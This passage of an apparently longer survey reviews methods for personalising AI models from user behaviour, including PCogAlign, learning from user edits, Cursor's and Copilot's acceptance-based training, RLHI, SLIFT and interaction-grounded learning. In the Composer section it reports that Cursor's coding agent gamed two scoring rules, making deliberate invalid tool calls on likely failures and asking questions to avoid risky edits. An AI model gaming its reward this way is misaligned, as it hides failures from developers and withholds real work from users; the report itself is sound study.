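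Some items call for an action more clearly than others. In a test item that Li and colleagues showed their reviewers, a policeman sees a boy in a crowd and asks which safety tips to share with children at events. In a training item, a grandmother who stocks shelves for a living asks, "What kind of party is this?" She may just want to know, and it is hard to say what her best action is after the answer.

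GPT-4o also wrote guidance for each test item, describing how the user wants to act and feel and what kind of help they would appreciate. It based this guidance on 100 general descriptions that annotators had checked, one for each user in each place. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then played the user in a simulated interview and rated the assistant's answer from 1 to 5 on five scales. Three scales measure personalisation, covering whether the answer suits the user's roles, helps them behave as they want to, and supports them emotionally. The other two measure relevance and conversational flow. The prompt includes a promise of a $100 bonus for each form the simulated user completes.

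The main score, the average of the five ratings, measures how well an answer's text appears to support the desired behaviour and feelings. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the answers produced them. To check the ratings, they asked people to compare PCogAlign's answers with those from the same VLM with only the role set in its prompt. In 200 test cases, people agreed with the automatic result (win, tie or loss) 88 per cent of the time.

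### Scores and win rates

The main experiments used Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, as both the assistant and the reward model. Each figure below is an average over four combinations of training and test users. An answer wins if the automatic judge scored it higher than the original model's answer to the same question.

| Method | Average score | Win rate |
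|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the role set | 3.748 | – |
| Role set in the prompt | 3.999 | 45.6% |
| PCogAlign's estimates and agents, no training | 4.063 | 48.9% |
| DPO with PCogAlign's reward model | 4.024 | 46.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers that a judge model picked | 4.033 | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on self-refined answers (best baseline) | 4.113 | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning with PCogAlign's reward model, without best-of-six | 4.118 | 51.3% |
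| Full PCogAlign | 4.154 | 53.8% |

The full method raised the score by 0.406. Telling the model who the user was accounted for 0.251 of that, or about three-fifths. Including the inferred cognition, the best action and the key points, still without training, added another 0.064. Selection and fine-tuning together accounted for the remaining 0.091.

The best baseline used self-refinement, in which the VLM scores, criticises and rewrites its own answer over three rounds before developers fine-tune it on the result. PCogAlign beat this baseline by 0.041 points on the five-point scale and by 2.4 percentage points in win rate. When either method did not beat the original model, it often tied with it. PCogAlign lost to the original model on about 18 per cent of items, and the self-refinement baseline lost to it on about 21 per cent.

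With 6,000 test items, the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent is about 0.6 percentage points, so the lead is probably not due to the choice of test items. But results also vary between training runs, and Li and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no measure of that variation. The 88 per cent agreement with people is also weaker support for this comparison, because it comes from pairs of methods whose average scores differ by about 0.16, and a gap of 0.04 is harder to judge.

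DPO barely helped. The three baselines that used it all scored 3.996, almost exactly the score from the role set in the prompt alone, and even PCogAlign's reward model brought DPO only to 4.024. PCogAlign's prompts scored higher than that without any training. Li and colleagues call the DPO effects very weak and suggest that they may not have used the most suitable preference algorithm. How much the same preference judgements help evidently depends on how developers train on them.

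The results for unfamiliar users are stronger. Li and colleagues divided the 20 role sets into two groups of ten, with the child and the repairman in the second. An assistant trained only on the first group scored 4.156 on the second, and one trained on the second group scored 4.151. The groups do share some individual roles, such as mother at home and member of the community. Even so, the first assistant may have learned to adapt to roles in general, or it may have learned a practical, supportive style that the judge likes for nearly everyone. These scores can't distinguish the two.

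### The effect of a better base model

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a smaller but newer model, in one of the four settings. The original model scored 3.755. With PCogAlign's prompts alone, and no reward model or training, it scored 4.210. Full PCogAlign scored 4.222, and the version without best-of-six selection scored 4.226, so nearly all of the improvement came from the prompts.

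Their explanation is that the newer model's candidates were already so good that choosing the best one added little. They point out that the version without best-of-six still uses the reward model to check that a candidate beats the ordinary role-set answer. But the prompts-only version doesn't use the reward model and was only 0.016 behind.

Changing the base model made a larger difference than training did. MiniCPM-V 2.6, another open VLM, scored 4.312 with PCogAlign's prompts and no training, compared with 4.154 for the full method on Qwen2-VL. It scored 4.248 when its prompt included three training examples from users with similar roles. If better models usually produce good candidates, this kind of reward model will help less, except perhaps in cases where those models still do poorly.

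### The verdict is not a probability

The mathematical objective involves P(a* | r, c), but the reward model never estimates this probability. The best action, a*, influences the key points, and through them the candidates, but it isn't part of the reward model's input. When the reward model compares the candidates, it generates its own predictions and judges which action is better.

A comparison would be a poor substitute for the probability anyway. Suppose answer A gives the child a 5 per cent chance of taking the best action and answer B gives 4 per cent. A correct judge picks A, just as it would if the chances were 95 and 90 per cent, even though the first two answers are nearly useless and the second two are excellent.

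Some reward models that write out their reasoning also produce a numerical reward. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the model writes an evaluation and then a verdict, and the reward is the log-probability of the word that names the winner. PCogAlign could report the same quantity, but it would indicate the reward model's confidence that A was better, not how likely the user is to act well.

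Estimating P(a* | r, c) would require repeated predictions. If the model predicted the child's reaction to an answer 100 times and 70 of the predictions matched a*, the estimate would be 0.7. Developers would then have to check such estimates against what children actually did. PCogAlign generates only one prediction for each answer in a comparison, and nobody checked these predictions, so the model's ability to predict real people's actions is untested.

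The verdict depends on which answer leads to better behaviour and feelings overall, so it could go to the safer reply in the earlier example, where the stated objective gave a higher score to the reply that left the child more likely to climb on the swing. In this respect, PCogAlign optimises something more sensible than its own formula, though less precisely defined.

### Does writing out the actions help?

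The best evidence for the reward model comes from human rankings. Li and colleagues asked people to rank the top three of the six candidates in 100 cases from each of the two training groups. Without the reward model, they used the first candidate, which people ranked best in 28 per cent of cases in one group and 31 per cent in the other. People ranked the reward model's choice best in 69 and 79 per cent of cases, and among the top three in 99 and 98 per cent.

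These large improvements also address a concern about the training data. In every training pair, the worse answer was meant for somebody else, so the reward model could have succeeded just by spotting such answers. That wouldn't help in the ranking test, because the VLM had written all six candidates for the right person. The reward model must also have learned something about quality, or retained it from the original VLM.

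The rankings compare the reward model only with no selection at all, so they can't show whether predicting actions was what helped. A simpler judge might have done equally well. The people who ranked the answers were also not the users in question, so they had to guess, for example, what would calm a child. Li and colleagues recruited their ten annotators, all postgraduate students, from among themselves and their lab, and describe no separate group for the rankings.

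Li and colleagues do compare their reward model with a judge model, and attribute the difference to the "cognition-aware and action-based" design. After fine-tuning, the version without best-of-six won 51.3 per cent of the time and the judge version 45.6. With DPO the gap was only 1.2 points. But the two versions differ in at least four ways:

- PCogAlign's reward model received training on pairs from negative role sets. The judge was the original VLM with a prompt.
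- The reward model received a description of the user's cognition. The judge received the role set, the picture and the question, and had to imagine being the user.
- The reward model wrote out two predicted actions before its verdict. The judge gave only a verdict.
- The judge chose between two answers, one of which was the ordinary role-set answer. PCogAlign compared several candidates with the ordinary answer and used the first one that beat it.

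Any of these could explain the gap. The fourth may matter a good deal, because fine-tuning on ordinary role-set answers lowered the score to 3.924, below the same model's score with the role set in its prompt. The judge could choose those answers as training examples, while PCogAlign's version excluded them.

A fair test of whether predicting actions helps would train a second reward model to compare answers without first writing the two actions, using the same training pairs, inferred cognition and candidates. If this model selected equally good answers, the predicted actions would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues do not report this experiment in the paper or in their replies to reviewers. Their prompts-only version removes the reward model, and their version without best-of-six still writes out the actions.

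The detailed scores are a weak, indirect reason to doubt that predicting actions is PCogAlign's main advantage. If it were, PCogAlign's lead over self-refinement should be largest on the scale for helping users behave as they want to, but it was smallest there, at 0.029 points. The lead was largest in conversational flow, at 0.061, and was 0.054 in emotional support. All of these differences are small, and better predictions of behaviour might also raise scores on the other scales.

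Both sets of methods also used predicted actions. Li and colleagues gave every baseline that involved training the same estimates of cognition and best action, and the same key points. The self-refinement baseline therefore generated its answers using a prediction of what the user ought to do, and it scored within 0.041 points of the full method. Such a prediction may be more useful for writing a good answer than for choosing between finished ones.

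### The reviewers' objections

In the paper's public reviews, two of the three reviewers thought the gains were small. Li and colleagues replied that the task was new, and that the 2.4-point lead was more impressive than it looked because they had strengthened the baselines with parts of their own method. This is a good defence of the method as a whole, but it doesn't help establish the value of the action-based reward model, because they had added so much else from the method to the baselines.

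After a reviewer asked whether repeating the procedure would lead to further gains, Li and colleagues ran a second round, using the trained assistant to generate the new candidates. The score rose from 4.161 to 4.170 for users from the same group as the training data and from 4.156 to 4.172 for users from the other group. The win rate rose from 53.3 to 54.7 per cent for the first group and stayed at 56.6 per cent for the second, while losses fell by a little over one percentage point in both. They took this as evidence that more rounds could bring more improvement, but the gains are much smaller than those from the first round and may be no larger than the normal variation between runs.

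Another objection was that nobody had checked the training data. Annotators had replaced about 1,000 test pictures, or 17 per cent, and the training pictures came from the same automatic process. If the same share were unsuitable, about 2,000 of the 12,000 training items would be affected. The share of bad pictures is probably lower, because some of the test pictures were replaced only for being repeated too often. Annotators had to revise only about 20 of the test questions.

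Li and colleagues replied that they had deliberately left the training data unchecked. People may refuse to let a developer train on pictures from their homes or hospital rooms, which would leave the developer with noisy public images. This constraint is realistic. The test results show that the method can tolerate some noise, but not how much better it would do with clean data or how often the negative role sets produced a wrong label.

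An ethics reviewer also worried about stereotypes. In the swing example, the father was a repairman while the mother was just a member of the community, and the reviewer warned that personalising by role builds in assumptions about what people are like. Li and colleagues replied that they had meant to contrast a mother with a repairman, not with a father. They had given mothers and fathers equal household responsibilities in the role definitions, and annotators had replaced pictures when too many showed women doing housework. Li and colleagues found this kind of bias in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The reviewer accepted that these steps significantly eased the concern.

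The replies deal mainly with household duties and pictures, but the same pattern appears in the list of role sets. The fireman, the policeman, the repairman, the chef and both security guards are fathers. The nurse, the teacher, the cashier, the waiter and the airport information clerk are mothers. There are exceptions, including a doctor who is a mother, but most of the 20 users in the training data have jobs traditional for their gender. Li and colleagues acknowledged that choosing so few combinations could introduce bias and advised companies to use a wider range.

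Even a perfectly balanced set of roles would leave a more basic problem for personalised alignment. PCogAlign treats two repairmen with the same five roles as the same user, although one may be an expert on playground equipment and the other may have only ever fixed boilers. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that roles leave out personality and background. The method adapts to a description of a type of person and cannot correct that description when an individual differs from it.

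### Later personalised reward models

PCogAlign has apparently had little direct follow-up. Li's list of publications includes no sequel. Wizwand's leaderboard for one of the four settings, *Personalized response selection on PCogAlignBench LS1->LS1*, lists 14 results, all from the original paper.

Later reward models also generate text before giving a verdict, but the text is about preferences and criteria. A judge prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) asks for a short explanation of the user's preference, followed by the number of the better response. *P-GenRM* itself turns a user's preference signals into structured chains of evaluation, and is meant to work for new users who have given little feedback. In *P-Check*, Seo and Lee train a separate model to generate a checklist of criteria for each judgement, because they think existing methods treat information about the user as too static. Both approaches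 start from evidence about the individual user, which PCogAlign lacks.

Work on personalised VLMs has also moved towards learning about particular people. *PersonaVLM* (2026) describes an assistant that remembers its user over a long period and reasons from those memories when it answers. Such an assistant could learn that the repairman at the swing has only ever fixed boilers. It could also record what he did after its last answer, and developers could compare that with a reward model's prediction.

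## Turning edits, acceptances and replies into rewards

Many products already record what users do with an assistant's output, so their developers can train on observed actions instead of predicted ones. They still have to decide what reward to assign to each action.

### Three signals in one edit

Suppose an assistant drafts "Hi Sam, hope you're well! The report is attached." and the user changes it to "Sam, the report is attached." In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues get three training signals from an edit like this. The first is the edited version, as a text for the policy to imitate. The second is a preference for the edited version over the draft. The third is a cost equal to the amount of editing, which is 4 here because the user deleted four words ("Hi", "hope", "you're" and "well"), ignoring capitals and punctuation.

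Write x for the prompt, y for the draft, y′ for the edited version and c for the edit distance between them. Each signal has its own loss, averaged over all the recorded edits:

- Imitation: −log π(y′ | x)
- Preference: −log σ(β log(π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))
- Cost: (f(x, y) − c)²

The imitation loss makes the short email more likely. The preference loss is the DPO loss from the first section. With β at 0.5, this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41 if training doubles the probability of the short email and halves the probability of the draft.

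The cost loss trains a model, f, to predict how much the user will edit a draft. Developers can then use −f as the reward in reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. This makes f an action-based reward model. It predicts only the total amount of editing, though, so a cost of 4 doesn't show which four words were the problem.

If the user sends the draft unchanged, y′ equals y and the cost is 0. The imitation loss still trains the policy to reproduce the draft, but the preference loss has zero gradient because the two terms inside σ cancel. An assistant that already writes well therefore produces few useful preference pairs.

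### From edits back to Bradley-Terry

To justify the preference loss, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that the user turns y into y′, and let π* be the ideal policy. They assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

The ideal policy keeps edit costs low without moving too far from the starting model π_ref, so π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / β), where c(x, y) is the average edit cost of draft y. If this policy is three times as likely to write a short email as a long one, the user must be three times as likely to shorten the long email as to lengthen the short one.

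There are two ways for this pair of emails to get into the log. Either the assistant wrote the long one and the user shortened it, or the assistant wrote the short one and the user lengthened it. Given that one of these happened, the probability that it was the first is

π_ref(y | x) q(y′ | x, y) / [π_ref(y | x) q(y′ | x, y) + π_ref(y′ | x) q(y | x, y′)]

If we substitute the assumption and the formula for π*, the π_ref terms cancel and the result is σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β). This is the Bradley-Terry model, with −c/β as the score. The paper omits the division by β, but its definition of π* requires it. If users change an average of four words in the long email and one in the short email, and β is 2, the probability that the short email is the edited version is 0.82.

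The assumption is quite strict because it requires every edit to have some chance of happening in reverse. It fails for a user who always cuts greetings and never adds one.

### Which signal to use

The theory also assumes that the user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft into the best possible text in one edit. Editing then leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the original distance between the assistant's output and the ideal.

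Imitation works well when γ is high. At most a tenth of the distance remains if γ is 0.9, but as much as four-fifths can remain if γ is 0.2. Collecting more data won't help in that case, because the policy is accurately imitating drafts that users only partly improved. Preference learning avoids this problem, since a partly improved draft is still better than the original, but it needs pairs that cover the kinds of answers the trained policy might give. Learning the cost doesn't depend on the assumption about reverse edits. In theory it is the most efficient method when the other two work poorly, provided that the cost depends on a few simple features and the starting model already writes good answers reasonably often.

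Developers won't usually know γ in advance. Misra and colleagues therefore train several policies and use a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option is best, to choose between them while people use the assistant. Once it has tried each policy, it picks the one with the lowest value of

average cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the algorithm has used that policy, and α controls how much it explores. Suppose policy A has an average cost of 0.40 after 15 uses and policy B has 0.50 after five. In round 21, with α at 0.5, their values are 0.17 and 0.11. The algorithm tries B again, because five uses are too few to rule it out.

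### Tests with simulated editors

The experiments used two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails, introduced in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024). A language model, Qwen3 32B, simulated all the users by editing each draft to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The list depended on which of four collections the source article came from, and the assistant had to work this out from the article.

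A "strong" user edited for every preference on the list, while a "weak" user edited for only some of them each time. The assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. It then wrote 200 texts for a strong user. The figures below are average edit distances divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
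|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing between the trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did worse when the edits were incomplete, as the theory predicts. Training on a strong user's edits nearly halved the amount of editing on summaries, while training on a weak user's edits made almost no difference. DPO did better than imitation with both weak users, but on summaries with a strong user it was worse than no training. Both DPO and the combined loss tended to produce policies that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output.

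The bandit never had the lowest cost, but its average was always within about 0.08 of the best. The combined loss was 0.15 behind the best in one case. On the paper's own measure of the worst shortfall, the two were almost equal, at 0.159 and 0.161. The main results were similar when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user in the tests.

Misra and colleagues did not test the policy trained on cost, because it was difficult to implement. Their experiments therefore do not show how well a reward model that predicts edits would work.

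### Code that developers kept

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used real edits from CodeBuddy, Tencent's code-completion tool. CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 requests a day. Each request marks a gap between two pieces of existing code. The system tracks this gap until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then records the code it contains. This works whether the developer accepted the suggestion, corrected it or typed something else.

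The recorded code is often far longer than a useful suggestion, so a language model cuts it down to the next logical unit. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether the tool should have suggested anything. Some examples are empty, to teach the model being trained when to suggest nothing, but too many of these made it suggest too little. In the main set of 50,000 examples, the best ratio was one empty example for every ten with code.

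Training uses the imitation loss, with the surrounding code as the prompt. This loss does not use the rejected suggestion, although Dong, Liang and colleagues attribute much of a correction's value to the flawed suggestion it replaces.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. The share of their code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent, so the higher acceptance rate wasn't just a result of making fewer suggestions. The researchers kept changing their methods, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from the edits. A comparison among users outside Tencent is more convincing. They accepted 25.01 per cent of suggestions from a model trained on conventional data and 37.55 per cent from the Echo model, though the paper doesn't explain how users were divided between the two.

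The final code may also be a quick workaround that the developer meant to replace. Dong, Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and say it will matter more as the model improves.

### Acceptance as a reward

Echo used acceptance only to measure success. Cursor, the code editor mentioned in the first section, uses it as the reward. Its Tab model suggests the developer's next change, and pressing the Tab key accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward:

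- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

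There is no separate reward model here, because the user's response supplies the reward. The training method, policy gradient, adjusts the model's parameters θ in the direction

E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

where s is the state of the code, a is the suggestion and R is the reward. Suggestions that users accept become more likely, and those they reject become less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next update. One such cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

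Cursor's new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the release to 12 September 2025. If both percentages are relative to the old model on similar requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

GitHub reported similar figures in 2025 for the next-edit suggestions in its Copilot tool. The last column below multiplies the other two changes together:

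| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but by far the largest rise in accepted suggestions, so the acceptance rate alone is a poor guide to how much a new model helps.

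GitHub uses acceptance to compare candidate models, not as the training reward. It first tried training on pull requests, which are finished changes that developers submit for review, but the resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code. Recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked better. During reinforcement learning, a large reasoning model graded the suggestions. GitHub then compared promising models by acceptance on a small share of real requests. Over one summer it tested nearly thirty candidates and released none.

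Augment, another maker of coding tools, had earlier claimed in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) that learning from what developers did in their editors helped as much as doubling the model's size and using ten times as much fine-tuning data.

### What counts as a rejection

Users of code-completion tools accept a suggestion by pressing a key, but the tool's developers have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method, which records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. This rule records a rejection even if the user is still reading the suggestion after ten seconds. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) argues that logs of acceptances and rejections alone are not enough to explain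 or predict developers' decisions.

Defining the signals is harder for agents that make larger changes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues applied the approach to Cursor's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, deriving rewards from users' responses to its work. They could release a new version as often as every five hours. In a randomised comparison, the new version's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10.3 per cent faster, which might have pleased users regardless of the quality of its code.

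Cursor changed two early scoring rules that the agent had learned to exploit. One rule discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a software tool, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. The other based part of the reward on the agent's edits, so the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

All these systems train one model for everybody. Some Copilot users told GitHub that it interrupted too often, while others wanted more suggestions, and GitHub was exploring ways to adapt to each developer's habits. Cursor's simplified reward would be easy to personalise. For a developer who hates interruptions, a reward of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one would raise the threshold for showing a suggestion to a 40 per cent chance of acceptance.

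### Replies that ask for something better

A user who is unhappy with a chatbot's answer often just asks again. A reply such as "Could you provide more details?" counts as an action under the test in the first section, because the user writes it to get a better answer.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied such replies by using GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 per cent were opening requests and 40 per cent were new requests later in a conversation. Another 27 per cent repeated a request with feedback, and 5 per cent repeated one without feedback. Only 1.25 per cent expressed satisfaction, so a system that learned from praise would have very little data.

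Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) has two methods. Both use a "persona", a summary of the user's preferences that a language model writes from earlier conversations.

In the first, user-guided rewrites, the model revises its answer in line with the user's reply. The revised answer and the original form a pair, with the revision marked as better. The model then trains on these pairs using DPO, with the persona added to the prompt. Such a pair resembles an edit, except that the user neither wrote nor saw the better version.

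The second method, user-based rewards, is for requests that received no useful reply. The model generates 64 answers, and an existing reward model, given the persona as part of its input, scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO. The user's past behaviour affects the reward only through the persona.

To test the methods, Jin and colleagues took the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged each new answer against ChatGPT's original one, using a persona it had written from the user's earlier conversations. The table gives win rates in per cent for versions of Llama 3.1 8B, all with a persona in the prompt:

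| Training | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites made without seeing the reply | 54.6 | 40.4 | 47.3 |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |
| Reward model without the persona | 54.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| User-based rewards | 62.3 | 44.7 | 52.5 |

User-guided rewrites raised the overall win rate by 23.6 points. But rewrites made without seeing the user's reply raised it by 16.0, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Seeing the replies added the other 7.6 points. Adding the persona to the reward model added 4.1 points overall and 8.1 in personalisation.

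Ten people also compared answers in 50 cases each. They preferred the model trained with user-guided rewrites to the untrained model 72.6 per cent of the time, and the one trained with user-based rewards 74.0 per cent of the time. They were judging on behalf of other people, and the comparison with the untrained model doesn't show how much the replies or personas contributed.

Replies are also noisy, and without a quality filter the gain from user-guided rewrites shrank to 2.5 points. Training on data from 1,268 users also gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

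Personalisation did not harm general performance here. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, user-based rewards scored 77.9 per cent, compared with 77.0 for the reward model without personas. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out mistakes in 10,000 maths solutions without correcting them. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

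### Different updates for different feedback

A single reply can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence email to Sam and gets four. She answers, "That's too long. Leave out the greeting. And what time is lunch?" She had already specified the length, but leaving out the greeting is a new preference, and the question about lunch is unrelated to the quality of the email. RLHI would use the whole message to guide one rewrite.

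Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, present SLIFT, a method from August 2026 that splits such replies into parts. It classifies each part by comparing it with the original task. Let V be the set of all answers that fully satisfy the task:

- A required fix is something that every answer in V already does, such as having two sentences.
- An optional refinement is something that only some answers in V do, such as leaving out the greeting.
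- Anything else, including unrelated requests and contradictory or unclear comments, leads to no update.

Required fixes change the model's default behaviour. SLIFT compares the model's word-by-word predictions with and without the fix in its input, and trains a small set of extra weights to make the first kind of prediction without seeing the fix. For each word of the logged answer, the loss is

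KL(π_new(· | x) ‖ π_old(· | x, fix)) + λ KL(π_new(· | x) ‖ π_old(· | x))

where KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The second term limits unrelated changes.

Optional refinements train a second set of weights to act as a reviewer. The reviewer reads the task and the model's answer, then either keeps the answer or lists changes for the model to make in a single revision. The method never computes a numerical reward, and the original model prepares all the training data.

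With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on MemoryBench from 49.17 to 55.85, while the best competing method reached 49.56. Ministral3-14B's score rose from 49.81 to 53.22, whereas training that model's default behaviour on both fixes and refinements gave only 51.05. Teaching the reviewer when to do nothing was also important. Without examples of this, Ministral's score on a test of following exact instructions fell from 69.71 to 57.63 per cent.

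The gains from real feedback were smaller. Ministral's win rate on new WildChat requests rose by only about one percentage point after training on replies from WildChat users. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest this is partly because real users gave fully usable feedback on 50.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 97.0 per cent for simulated users.

SLIFT also isn't personalised. The reviewer sees the task and the answer, but not who is asking. If one user dislikes greetings and another expects them, the reviewer can't treat the same request from each of them differently.

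### Learning what each user's signals mean

In most of the methods so far, developers decide in advance what an action means, for example that a Tab press is good and a deleted word is bad. This is risky when people use the same signal differently. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. A reward based on clicks would make the older users look much more satisfied.

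Interaction-grounded learning tries to discover which signals indicate satisfaction without ever observing satisfaction itself. In this version, a recommender shows item a to user u and receives a signal z, such as a click or an emoji. The user's hidden reaction r is 1 if they are satisfied, 0 if they are indifferent and −1 if they are dissatisfied. The method relies on two main conditions:

- Each user expresses a given reaction in the same way for all items. Once the user and the reaction are known, the signal doesn't depend on the item.
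- Reactions other than indifference are rare. If the system chose items at random, the user would be indifferent more than half the time.

The derivation also assumes that, for a given user, each signal corresponds to only one reaction.

The algorithm learns to guess which item it showed from the user's identity and the signal. If the signal means indifference, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | z, u) = P(a | u) · P(r = 0 | a, u) / P(r = 0 | u) ≤ 2 P(a | u)

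The inequality holds because P(r = 0 | a, u) is at most 1 and, by the second condition, P(r = 0 | u) is more than 1/2. An indifferent signal can therefore make an item at most twice as likely as it was before, so if a signal makes an item more than twice as likely, the user wasn't indifferent.

Suppose a news app picks one of ten articles at random for a user who likes two of them and doesn't care about the rest. She posts a skull emoji under the ones she likes and scrolls past the others. Before she reacts, each article has a 0.1 probability of being the one shown. If she posts a skull, the probability rises to 0.5 for each of the two she likes, which is above the limit of 0.2, so the skull can't mean indifference. If she scrolls on, the probability is 0.125 for each of the other eight, which is below the limit. If another user posts skulls under everything, all ten articles stay at 0.1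 and the algorithm ignores that user's skulls.

This doesn't reveal whether the skull is praise or criticism. If dissatisfaction is impossible, it must be praise. Otherwise, the algorithm needs at least one signal that is known to be negative, such as a dislike button. It assigns these rewards:

- 0 if the signal makes the item at most twice as likely
- −1/α if it makes the item more than twice as likely and is known to be negative
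- 1 in all other cases

Here α is the assumed share of bad reactions that come with a known negative signal. If α is 0.5, half the bad reactions get a reward of −2 and the other half wrongly get 1. Their average reward is −0.5, so the system still learns to avoid those items.

### Three tests of interaction-grounded learning

The first test was a simulation with 100 users and 100 words. Half the words were good and half were bad, but half the users gave them the opposite meanings. The algorithm correctly split the users into two groups and the words into two groups.

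The second used posts from the Facebook pages of five American news organisations in 2016, treating each page's readers as one type of user. Maghakian and colleagues simulated the readers' reactions and estimated from the real totals which posts each group would like. They told the algorithm only that the angry reaction was negative. It performed consistently across the five groups. Rewards based on emoji reactions or comments, which Facebook had favoured at different times, worked well for some groups and badly for others, and the comment reward increased dissatisfaction in three of the five.

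The third test used millions of real interactions from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. Its existing reward combined signals that engineers had tuned by hand. Relative to that system, the three-reaction version of the algorithm got 1.067 times as many clicks, 1.029 times as many likes and 1.072 times as many dislikes. All three 95 per cent confidence intervals include 1, so the results show only that the two were about equal, although the paper's discussion says the algorithm outperformed the hand-built reward. Equal performance is still useful because the algorithm didn't need the engineers' tuning. The version without dissatisfaction increased dislikes by about a third.

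Each user in these tests gave feedback only once, so the algorithm must have relied on what users had in common. The results don't show whether it could learn one person's habits from repeated use.

Both conditions are also harder to meet for an AI assistant than for a recommender. People may copy code they like but not advice they like, which would violate the first condition. The second is harder to meet because someone who has asked a question usually cares about the answer, so indifference may not be the normal reaction.

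## Scoring an agent's own actions for a particular user

The systems in the previous section produce text or recommendations, which have little effect until the user acts on them. An agent can itself order goods, move meetings and send messages. Its developers can still learn from what users do, but they also have to score the agent's own steps.

An agent can complete a task correctly without doing it in the way that suits the user. For example, a user might ask for new running shoes, and the agent might buy a well-reviewed pair in her size but in leather, which she never wears. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on live websites, using requests such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". Without the user's browsing history, GPT-5.4-mini completed the generic task in about 80 per cent of single-website cases. Full success also required using the user's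 preferred site and applying their preference, and the model never achieved it.

Developers can reward an agent for each step or for the whole task. A whole-task reward needs only one judgement at the end, but it doesn't show whether a failure came from the search, the filter or the payment. Scoring each step shows this and lets the agent reject a bad step before taking it. However, someone has to label the steps, and many of them, such as opening a menu, have nothing to do with the user's tastes.

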